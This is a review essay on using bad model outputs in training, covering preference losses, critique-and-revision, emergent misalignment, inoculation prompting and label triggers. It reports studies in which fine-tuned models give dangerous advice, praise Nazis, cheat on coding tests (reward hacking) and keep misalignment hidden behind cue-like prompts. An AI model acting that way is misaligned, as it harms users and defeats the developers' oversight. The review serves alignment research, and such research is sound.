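D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also thought that DPO was too loose a way to train on the pairs. A pair shows which response is better but not whether either is good. If a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, making a chosen response worth 8 more likely could make the model worse. Their alternative, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), comes in two main versions. Write r(y) for β × a(y), the log-ratio of a response scaled as in DPO, with y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. The losses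 for one pair are

APO-zero loss = −σ(r(y_w)) + σ(r(y_l))

APO-down loss = σ(r(y_w)) − σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

APO-zero is for chosen responses that are better than what the model usually writes. It raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, using a separate loss term for each. APO-down is for a model that already writes better responses than the chosen ones. It lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers the rejected one's more.

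An extreme case shows how APO-zero differs from DPO. Suppose both responses become far less probable, so that r is −5 for the chosen response and −10 for the rejected one. The DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.007, close to its minimum of 0, because it depends only on the gap between the two values of r. The APO-zero loss barely changes, from 0 to −0.007. If r were +5 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one, the APO-zero loss would reach −0.99, close to its minimum of −1.

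D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts to test the pairs and the losses together. The table shows the token overlap between the two responses in a pair, then the change in Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama started at 41.45%.

| Source of the pairs | Overlap | SFT on chosen | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
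| Llama's draft and GPT-4 Turbo's revision (CLAIR) | 43% | +0.65 | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| Two Llama answers, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | 39% | +0.65 | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| Two answers from other models, already ranked | 18% | −1.95 | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| Llama's answer and a new one by GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | +2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

The CLAIR pairs gave the largest gain. Having a stronger model write the chosen responses doesn't seem to fully explain this, because when GPT-4 Turbo wrote new answers instead of revising Llama's (last row), DPO and both versions of APO made Llama worse.

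But the gain depended on the loss. With DPO, the revision pairs were worth almost nothing on this test, and the ranked pairs did much better. SFT on the revisions alone did about as well as DPO on the full pairs. (The SFT results in the first two rows match to the last digit, including their averages and spreads, so one of them may be a copying error.)

The figures also make CLAIR look somewhat better than it is, because each is the best of 18 checkpoints from one training run. The average gain for CLAIR with APO-zero was 2.93 points. On a second version of the test, the best gain was 5.95 points for CLAIR and 5.35 for Llama's own ranked answers. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges chat responses, the ranked answers did better than CLAIR.

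It's also unclear that small edits explain the result, because GPT-4 Turbo rewrote a good deal of each answer. The average revision changed about 1,100 characters, and the overlap between draft and revision was 43%, only a little more than the 39% between two separate answers by Llama. Lighter editing might help, but when the two versions are nearly identical, lowering the probability of the draft can also lower the probability of the text it shares with the revision.

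### Revisions alone or revision pairs?

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two uses directly in *Reflect*, with a result that looks decisive. They had GPT-4.1 Mini answer real users' questions with a list of principles in its prompt. The model then scored its own answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any score fell below 3, it wrote a critique and a revision. The researchers trained one copy of the model on the revisions with SFT and another on draft-revision pairs with DPO, then tested both without the principles in the prompt. A larger model, GPT-4.1, graded how well the answers followed the principles.

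| Training | Average score out of 5 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.68 |
| DPO on 1,364 draft-revision pairs | 1.70 |
| SFT on 1,664 revisions | 4.60 |

However, SFT and DPO were run with very different settings. The learning-rate multiplier, which scales the size of each training step, was 2 for SFT and 0.1 for DPO. SFT also made three passes through the data, compared with two for DPO, and half of its prompts included the principles. DPO's score barely moved, perhaps only because its training was too weak.

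The quality of the drafts may explain the rest. GPT-4.1 Mini was given the principles when it wrote them, and on a separate set of prompts its drafts averaged 4.55 and its final answers 4.65. If the drafts used for training were about as good, SFT on them might have raised the score nearly as much as SFT on the revisions. DPO had only a small improvement to learn from, and it trained the model away from responses that already did most of what Bell and colleagues wanted. A model learns little about a principle from a revision pair in which both responses follow it. Drafts written without the principles would have contrasted more with the revisions.

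Bell and colleagues also report that using one of their fine-tuned models in the draft-and-revise procedure could give worse answers than using the ordinary model. They suspect that the fine-tuned models had learned to mention the principles by name without following them, so the self-check passed answers that needed work. Training on revisions can apparently teach a model what a corrected answer looks like, which makes its remaining faults harder to catch.

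### Training on the criticism itself

The methods so far discard the critique after using it to write a revision. But the critique contains information that the revision may not, including which part of the draft was wrong and why. In *Reasons to Reject?*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) use written judgments to find the faulty tokens in a response and train the model to make only those tokens less likely.

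Their method, Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT), has the model read a flawed response twice. The first time, its input includes the real criticism, and the second time, it includes false praise. A faulty token should be more probable after criticism that describes the fault. CUT flags a token when

p(token | request, criticism) > λ × p(token | request, praise)

where p also depends on the earlier tokens of the response, and λ is a constant that sets how strict the test is. In the yoghurt note, suppose the word "pig" has probability 0.30 after a criticism about insults and 0.05 after praise. With λ at 1.5, CUT flags it, since 0.30 is more than 0.075. The word "yoghurt" should have about the same probability both times, so it passes. Training then applies a weighted unlikelihood loss to the flagged tokens and the SFT loss to the others. A further term trains the model to reproduce the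 flawed response when the criticism is in the prompt, which makes the criticism work as a label.

Xu and colleagues compared CUT with both uses of revisions, using 1,317 responses with written judgments. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of DaVinci003, the OpenAI model that LIMA was also compared with. The table shows how often each version of Llama 2 13B won.

| Training | Starting from the base model | Starting from the chat model |
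| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.9% | 81.1% |
| SFT on revisions | 4.0% | 79.3% |
| DPO on draft-revision pairs | 3.1% | 83.2% |
| CUT | 61.1% | 90.7% |

The gap in the first column is probably due as much to the quality of the revisions as to the methods, because the model in training wrote its own revisions and a base model is bad at that. CUT also trained directly on the judged responses that were satisfactory. LIMA did well after SFT on 1,000 good responses, so part of CUT's gain from the base model may have come from ordinary imitation. The chat model is a fairer test because it could write decent revisions, and CUT still led by more than seven points. That lead supports the idea that a revision leaves out part of what a critique contains.

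Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, go further and make the critique the only training target. The model receives a question and a possibly wrong answer as input, and training raises the probability of a critique written by GPT-4o:

loss = −log π(critique | question, answer)

The researchers took 50,000 questions and answers, mostly in mathematics and science, from educational websites. They then tested whether models trained to criticise answers had become better at solving problems. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

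| Training data for Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 37.4% |
| The website answers, as targets | 20.2% |
| Website answers that GPT-4o judged correct, as targets | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o's own answers, as targets | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the website answers, as targets | 48.6% |

Training the model to imitate the website answers nearly halved its accuracy, while training it to criticise the same answers raised its accuracy by 11 points. Two other base models also did better when trained on critiques than on any of the three kinds of answers, by 3.5 and 6.7 points.

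This experiment provides less evidence about bad outputs in particular. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct, so many of the critiques explained why an answer was right. The critiques also gave the model a lot of GPT-4o's reasoning, though the fourth row suggests that copying GPT-4o's solutions would not have been enough. The experiment used mathematics, where errors are definite, and doesn't show whether learning to criticise dangerous advice would stop a model from giving it.

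### When revision goes wrong

SFT makes its target text more likely whether or not that text is good, so training on a revision that is still harmful reinforces the harmful text, just as training on an unrevised draft would. Using bad outputs as drafts therefore depends on the model being able to find and fix their faults.

Some small models can't reliably criticise and revise their own outputs. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) suppressed the refusals of four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by removing a single direction from their activations, much as Kissane and colleagues had done. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and revised them. Revision made the answers of the two models built on Llama 3.1 much less harmful. One of these models, which DeepSeek had trained to reason at length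 before answering, produced no harmful revisions in several categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved less because they often missed the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer better. Ordinary Llama 3.1 tended to find the problem but then added a warning and left the dangerous content in place.

Removing the refusals may have caused some of these failures. Afterwards, Qwen2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong, and its score on that test of moral judgment fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance. It still did well on multiple-choice safety questions, so it seems to have kept much of the relevant knowledge but not used it in open-ended critiques. A developer who removes a model's refusals to get bad drafts may therefore damage its ability to criticise them. Chacón Menke and Tan did not fine-tune any model on the revisions.

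Even a capable critic can miss the main problem if it is given an irrelevant principle. If the first principle drawn for the yoghurt note had been about sexism, the model might have correctly found none, tidied the wording and left the laxatives in. Several rounds with different principles make this less likely, but the principles are drawn at random, so a relevant one may never come up.

The list of principles limits what revision can fix. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, trained the base model Mistral 7B twice with critique, revision and DPO, changing only the principles. They inferred one list from people's choices between chatbot answers. The other list drew on the reasons people gave for such choices and on their general wishes for AI, and put more weight on ethics and safety. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harm, the model trained with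 the first list made harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of its responses, compared with 11% for the other model. The two models did equally well on a test of general knowledge.

Revisions can also introduce faults that the drafts did not have. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tested a version of Constitutional AI on Llama 3 8B. Zhang first trained the model on a public instruction-following dataset, then had it revise its own harmful answers and used about 10,000 of the revisions for SFT. Zhang then applied DPO to 5,000 pairs of the new model's answers, with GPT-4o as the judge. The success rate of harmful prompts fell from 71% to 42%. But the average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because replies to follow-up questions got worse, and the model sometimes ended its answers by repeatedly wishing the user a great day.

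Zhang traced the repetition to strings of emojis in many of the revisions. In Zhang's account, the small model copied this pattern and extended it to whole sentences. Zhang concludes that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models. A simpler explanation is that nobody had checked the revisions for problems other than harm.

In a follow-up, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang used GPT-4o-mini to remove emojis, loops and broken sentences from the revisions and the later answer pairs, without changing whether a response complied or refused. Training then ran smoothly, and the share of pairs in which the model favoured the chosen response rose from 32% early on to 68% by the end. Zhang takes this as evidence that cleaning prevents the collapse. But the project didn't measure repetition, safety or helpfulness in the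 finished model's answers, and a smooth training curve can't show whether a model will repeat itself. The remedy is plausible, and it moves part of the work from the small model to a stronger one.

### How bad does the draft have to be?

Several of the methods that gained most from revision did not start from especially bad drafts. CLAIR's drafts were the ordinary answers of a competent chatbot, and more than half of the answers in *Critique Fine-Tuning* were probably correct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the drafts were decent advice, yet the final rewrite still accounted for most of the improvement. The revision of a harmless draft can evidently be worth training on, as long as the draft falls short in a way the reviser can recognise.

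Bad drafts offer more to correct. In *Reflect*, Bell and colleagues compared first attempts with final answers on prompts designed to provoke harm. Revision reduced the share of ratings that found a violation of the principles from 47% to 13% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and from 8% to 3% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose by only a tenth of a point because most of its first attempts needed no correction.

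Rewriting answers that are already acceptable can do slight harm. When Bell and colleagues used principles that GPT-4.1 Mini already followed well, its first answers violated them 0.27% of the time. One round of an older method that revised more freely raised the rate to 0.60%. Their own method, which revises only low-scoring answers, lowered it to 0.20%. These differences are too small to prove much, but they are consistent with the fall in helpfulness that Bai and colleagues saw with each round of revision.

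In these *Reflect* tests, the model's bad drafts were failed attempts to follow the principles. Constitutional AI instead gets its drafts from a model with no training to avoid harm, and it is not clear that these are better starting points for revision. They contain many faults, including kinds that a careful model would rarely produce. But a base model trained only on the revisions is not trained on those faults, and it might learn as much from good answers that a model wrote directly with the principles in its prompt.

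A developer could test whether deliberately harmful drafts are useful by building three datasets from the same prompts and principles. One would contain direct answers, another revisions of the model's best attempts, and the third revisions of deliberately harmful drafts. The developer would then train a copy of the same base model on each dataset. If revisions of the harmful drafts produced no better a model than revisions of the best attempts, developers could stop collecting harmful drafts and would no longer need a helpful-only model to produce them.

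## The view that bad outputs may be imitated if they are labelled

Revision keeps the bad draft out of the training target. The labelling view holds that a developer can also train the model to write the bad draft, as long as a label ties it to a context that users never supply.

### Bad outputs as plain targets

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. On a set of open-ended questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts evoked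 coding. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Kolář countered it with rejected responses.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen 32B on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. The model then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 18% to 39% of the time, compared with 6% for a Qwen model trained on insecure code. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters showed the effect.

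A commenter on their post doubts that the effect is so broad. They note that on questions Betley and colleagues had registered in advance, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 5.7% of the time, close to the rate of a jailbroken GPT-4o, and argue that bad medical advice is similar to other bad advice. The researchers reply that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting the murder of a husband is a large change. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found the effect again, with models fine-tuned on the same three topics giving misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts on other subjects.

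Safety training offers little protection against misalignment caused by fine-tuning on bad outputs. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and a helpful-only version of it on wrong advice in fields from law to car maintenance. Both became misaligned to a similar degree. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and correct advice in the same fields caused none.

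### What the model learns about itself

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned on the original tests, so the insecure code alone could not have caused the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant can supply insecure code on request without any ill will, whereas one that inserts it unasked looks malicious. On this account, fine-tuning makes the model more like whatever character would plausibly have written the outputs, and the model then answers unrelated questions as that character too.

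Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. When they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes took on a "bad boy persona".

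These characters probably come from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for the features' likely sources and found many stories about villains and domination. Steering a single feature made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time.

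One result fits this account less well. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became somewhat misaligned. They suggest that the model perceived malice in the data anyway. If so, a developer cannot easily tell from reading a dataset what a model will learn from it.

### Giving the bad text another explanation

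A label can supply the innocent explanation that the insecure code lacked. For the mould question x and the marker c ("unsafe answer:"), the SFT loss on the two answers is

loss = −log π(safe answer | x) − log π(bleach and vinegar | x, c)

The model can make both terms small by giving the dangerous answer only when c is present. The formula doesn't guarantee that it will do so, because both answers depend on the same weights.

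Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this idea, which they call conditional training, on models of 124 million parameters. They used a classifier to score every sentence in the pretraining text for toxicity, and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence according to its score. The model learned to predict all the text, including the toxic sentences. When they generated text from the model, they began with the good marker, and the average toxicity score of the output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

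They compared this with filtering, which discards low-scoring documents and repeats the rest to keep the amount of training equal. They also tested both methods on two other faults, leaking personal information and writing badly formatted Python. Filtering was always best or second best at reducing the fault, and beat the markers on Python. But on personal information and Python, filtering left the model's predictions furthest from those of a much larger model (GPT-3 for personal information, the code-writing model Codex for Python). Korbak and colleagues read this as a loss of ability. However, the measure is indirect, and the filtered model did better than the labelled one on a test of writing code that works.

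The markers worked better when they were used throughout pretraining. On personal information, the model trained this way scored 0.0013 (lower is better), while the best score from adding feedback only for the second half of training was 0.0018. No method made the models safe against an adversary. The scores kept rising over ten rounds in which another model searched for prompts that provoke bad output.

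### Toxic text in pretraining

The argument for keeping bad text in the training data is that a model must learn to recognize such text to avoid producing it. Models trained on filtered data are worse at detecting toxicity, as *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) also found.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this matters for later training. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, and then tried to make each version less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on one of their two tests.

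| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering of internal activations | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model worse and every treated model better. Li and colleagues explain this by suggesting that a model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so the concepts' directions overlap. In a small artificial model, the rarest concepts overlapped most with others. Pushing a model away from a rare concept therefore disturbs unrelated ones. With more examples of toxicity, the direction for that concept overlaps less with others. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the activations of the model trained on the 4chan text.

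The benefit has limits. Under steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the text came from 4chan, and rose beyond that. SFT, which most developers use first, gained less than two points. The experiment also covered only rude and hateful language in a small model, so its results may not apply to an assistant that sabotages its user's code.

The 4chan text carried no labels, so this is evidence that bad text can be useful, but not that labels make it safe. Li and colleagues also tested two earlier methods that annotate each passage with its toxicity and ask the model for non-toxic text. These scored 22.0 and 19.0, better than DPO on either model. But Li and colleagues appear to have annotated only the clean corpus, which contained little toxicity to label.

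In the emergent misalignment experiments, fine-tuning on a few thousand bad answers harmed GPT-4o's general behaviour far more than training on billions of tokens of 4chan harmed Olmo. A likely reason is that a base model learns to model forum posts as the writing of many different people, whereas fine-tuning presents every bad answer as the assistant's own.

### Inoculation prompting

Fine-tuning data often mix traits a developer wants with unwanted ones. Inoculation prompting deals with this by asking for the unwanted traits during training. Tan and colleagues illustrate the method with two harmless traits.

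1. They took school mathematics questions and rewrote the correct answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Suppose the developer wants the capitals but not the Spanish.
2. They put a system prompt before every example: "You always speak in Spanish."
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these examples with the ordinary SFT loss.
4. They removed the system prompt and asked unrelated questions in English.

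With a prompt about Spanish, the model answered in English, often in capitals. With a prompt about capital letters, it answered in Spanish and rarely used capitals. Without either prompt, it learned both habits.

Tan and colleagues think the prompt works by making the unwanted trait less surprising. Suppose the model would start an answer in Spanish with probability 0.001 under an ordinary prompt and 0.95 when told to speak Spanish. The loss on that first word is 6.9 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, so the model has almost nothing left to learn about answering in Spanish. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any less surprising, so training still teaches them.

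Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets (insecure code, reward hacking and the unpopular tastes), and emergent misalignment likewise fell sharply in all three. Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating, for example by writing code that passes the supplied tests and does nothing else. The prompt has to describe the trait, since one that resembled a working prompt but didn't mention the errors in the code gave no protection. Even with a good prompt, the models still wrote insecure code once the prompt was removed, perhaps because it described only the evil character and not the habit of writing such code.

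In a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method against bad habits. They trained the base model Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that all cheated, with instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model still solved more problems correctly than the base model did. They think it learned Python syntax and instruction-following from the cheating solutions. The method also reduced flattery of users who had made mistakes, toxic replies on a debating forum, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

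Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions which best provoked a behaviour before training usually gave the best protection against it. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings, which supports the idea that the label works by removing surprise. But none of the instructions made Qwen 2 cheat before training, and they still worked as inoculations, so surprise may not be the whole explanation. Small changes in wording also mattered, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". In two of the six models they tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when asked.

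Both papers used SFT. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reinforcement learning, on tasks where a model could learn to cheat. By Dubiński and colleagues' account, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the resulting emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began to use the technique in training Claude. (The "stop at nothing" instruction in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments was different, because good responses followed it.)

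### A new word as the label

An ordinary sentence makes an imperfect label because users may write something like it. A word that the developer invents should be safer, but it means nothing to the model at first, and Tan and colleagues found that irrelevant labels don't work. They also found that training can give a label meaning. After they taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "Alice", which they had linked to capital letters, worked less well.

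O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, built a larger version of this. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model and trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. The documents describe AIs that give harmful answers for safety research in a quarantine mode, marked by the token, and behave well elsewhere. After general chat training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 examples of risky advice with the token in the system prompt, then tested it without the token.

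The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same prompts but not the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model also kept harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German. But ordinary inoculation prompting, without the documents, did better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests.

In reinforcement learning that rewarded only risky advice, the new token was more reliable than ordinary inoculation prompting when the model had been trained on the broadest set of documents. Every training run then stayed close to zero misalignment without the token, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. But the method didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model, and using 1.8 billion tokens of documents instead of 300 million made the results worse. O'Brien and colleagues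 suspect that, with so many examples, the model retained the misbehaviour better than the condition attached to it.

### Misbehaviour behind a similar cue

The main objection to labels is that a user can still trigger the bad behaviour by accident, by saying something similar to the label. O'Brien and colleagues tested their model with the prompt "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode", which uses the English word instead of the token. The rate of risky advice rose from 21% to 51%, about as high as in the model without the documents. The words "sandbox" and "simulation" raised it to 38% and 43%.

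Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with the malicious-assistant prompt while training it on insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers even under innocent prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another test, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format those answers had used. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most runs, but the rate was close to 100% when the test also included that prompt. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could also make the model say it was Hitler. A differently worded inoculation had far fewer triggers, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the label.

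Conditional misalignment also appears when a developer adds good data without using a label. The table compares ordinary questions with versions that resemble the bad part of the training data.

| Training | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, questions with a cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | up to 8.7% (a fishing trip) |
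| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code, 10% good chats | under 0.4% | 25% (answer as a Python string) |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | near 0% | 0.4% (answer as a Python string) |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% (materials for a class) |

Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 good examples were enough to suppress misalignment after training on insecure code. The third row suggests that even much larger repairs can leave a very small amount of misalignment. The last row weakens Betley and colleagues' control, because a legitimate reason for insecure code hid some of the misalignment instead of preventing it, though GPT-4o showed almost none of this effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw the same pattern at Anthropic, where safety training on chats removed misalignment from chats but left up to 70% of it on some tests of agents.

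A model can evidently treat whatever distinguishes the bad examples, such as fish, as a label. With a deliberate label, the developer at least knows the intended cue and can test prompts close to it. But prompts with the opposite meaning can also work as cues, and nobody can list them all.

Training conditions that resemble Anthropic's reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for them. After training on wrong answers it had written itself, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time when the prompt was repeated, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. With milder or opposite prompts, the model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers. Training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in the same way. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning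 behind the wrong answers lowered misalignment under the training prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they only suggest why Anthropic's results were better.

Researchers have also tried to improve the labels. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) keeps the label on examples that mix wanted and unwanted traits and gives other examples neutral prompts. Averaged over six experiments, the unwanted trait leaked less and the wanted one survived better, although in one experiment a single neutral prompt made leakage worse. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports another variant with fewer surprising triggers and offers a useful way to measure them. If U is how often a model shows the unwanted trait, the strength of a trigger is

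[ U(trained, trigger) − U(trained, neutral) ] − [ U(original, trigger) − U(original, neutral) ]

The second bracket matters because a prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" makes almost any model behave worse, even one that was never trained on bad data.

### Leaving the bad text out

The opposing policy is to remove bad text and accept losing whatever else it contained. Its supporters would predict that a model trained without bad examples has no hidden bad behaviour that a stray cue could trigger. Supporters of labels would predict that such a model is worse at recognising bad outputs and harder to correct later, and that filters miss enough bad text to do damage anyway.

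The evidence leans towards keeping some bad text in pretraining data. Models trained on filtered data were worse at identifying toxicity, and Olmo was easier to correct after training on 4chan data. The villain stories that Vetter and colleagues traced may be an exception, because removing them might leave a model with no evil character to adopt. The searches suggest where the features come from, but they don't show what a model trained without those stories would be like.

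In fine-tuning, labels make most sense when a developer can't separate bad outputs from good ones. Reinforcement learning is the clearest case, since a model may discover how to cheat on a task that also teaches it to program. Google DeepMind found that filtering SFT data has problems too. Dubiński and colleagues detected conditional misalignment when insecure code made up only 5% of the data, so a filter that left that share of unlabelled bad examples in the remaining data could leave a hidden problem.

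Results from O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it is better to leave bad outputs out when the developer can separate them. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, their model gave such advice 0% of the time and was misaligned on 2% of the broader tests, and mentioning quarantine made no difference. After fine-tuning with the label, those rates rose to 21% and 17%. The model also learned to answer in German from the same data, but good advice written in German could have taught it that.

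## Which end of a preference pair carries the signal

A developer who trains on preference pairs can spend money on better chosen responses or on more useful rejected ones. Suppose the best answer to the mould question that the developer can afford is a mediocre one, "Try a bathroom cleaner", and the model already writes better answers. SFT on the mediocre answer would probably make the model worse. The developer could instead mark it as chosen and pair it with a rejected response that falsely claims mould dies off once it turns black.

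Pan and colleagues (2025) find that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, so a pair of poor responses should teach a model little. But Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, find that training on the gap in quality between two poor responses can improve a model whose own responses are better than both.

### The distribution that DPO aims for

Pan and colleagues derive the distribution that minimizes the DPO loss. Let π_w(y | x) be how often response y appears as the chosen response to prompt x, and π_l(y | x) how often it appears as the rejected one. They assume the two responses in a pair are drawn independently.

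Take any two responses, a and b. Pairs with a chosen and b rejected appear in proportion π_w(a) × π_l(b), and the reverse pairs in proportion π_w(b) × π_l(a). The loss is smallest when the model's predicted preference, σ(m), equals the share of these pairs in which a is the chosen response. That happens when

m = log[ π_w(a) / π_l(a) ] − log[ π_w(b) / π_l(b) ]

The margin m is also β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Dividing by β and removing the logarithms gives

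π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [ π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) ]^(1/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The best distribution for DPO therefore takes the reference model's probabilities, raises those of responses that appear more often as chosen than as rejected, and lowers the others.

Suppose β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, so that π_l equals π_ref. The two cancel, leaving π_DPO = π_w, so the trained model reproduces the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve, and they expect the rejected responses to matter less. If the bleach-and-vinegar answer is almost never chosen, changing how often it is rejected barely changes the ratio for the good answers.

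They also analyse a version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the model generates new rejected ones as it trains, much as in SPIN. When β is small, the update weight is close to one half for every pair. The average of ∇ log π(y) over a model's own samples is zero because probabilities sum to 1, so the push against the rejected responses cancels on average. This leaves something close to SFT on the chosen responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The two methods scored similarly in their experiments. On the chat test AlpacaEval 2, this online DPO reached 37.6 and SFT reached 35.8.

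### Changing one end at a time

To test the theory, Pan and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had had SFT but no preference training. They used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into tiers from best to worst. One set of runs kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, while another kept the worst as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. The table shows how many points the model gained when the chosen or rejected response varied across its full range of tiers, with prompts from two public datasets.

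| Test | Better chosen, UltraFeedback | Worse rejected, UltraFeedback | Better chosen, Open Assistant 2 | Worse rejected, Open Assistant 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | +10.7 | +2.9 | +5.7 | +1.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +6.1 | +3.5 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | +3.4 | +2.3 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +1.1 | +1.4 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
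| IFEval (precise instructions) | +0.9 | +1.4 | +5.8 | +0.2 |

For chat, the quality of the chosen response clearly mattered more than that of the rejected one. But with the UltraFeedback prompts, a worse rejected response improved every score, and on mathematics and precise instructions it helped slightly more than a better chosen one. The scores for chat, knowledge and instructions rose with every step down in rejected quality. Pan and colleagues describe the effect of the rejected responses as having no steady trend, which fits the Open Assistant results but not these three scores.

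Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between it and the rejected one, so these runs cannot separate the effect of quality from that of gap size. A further experiment on UltraFeedback separates them. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 when the chosen responses were held constant. This is the paper's strongest evidence, though it rests mainly on a test that rewards good writing and therefore favours training on good examples to copy.

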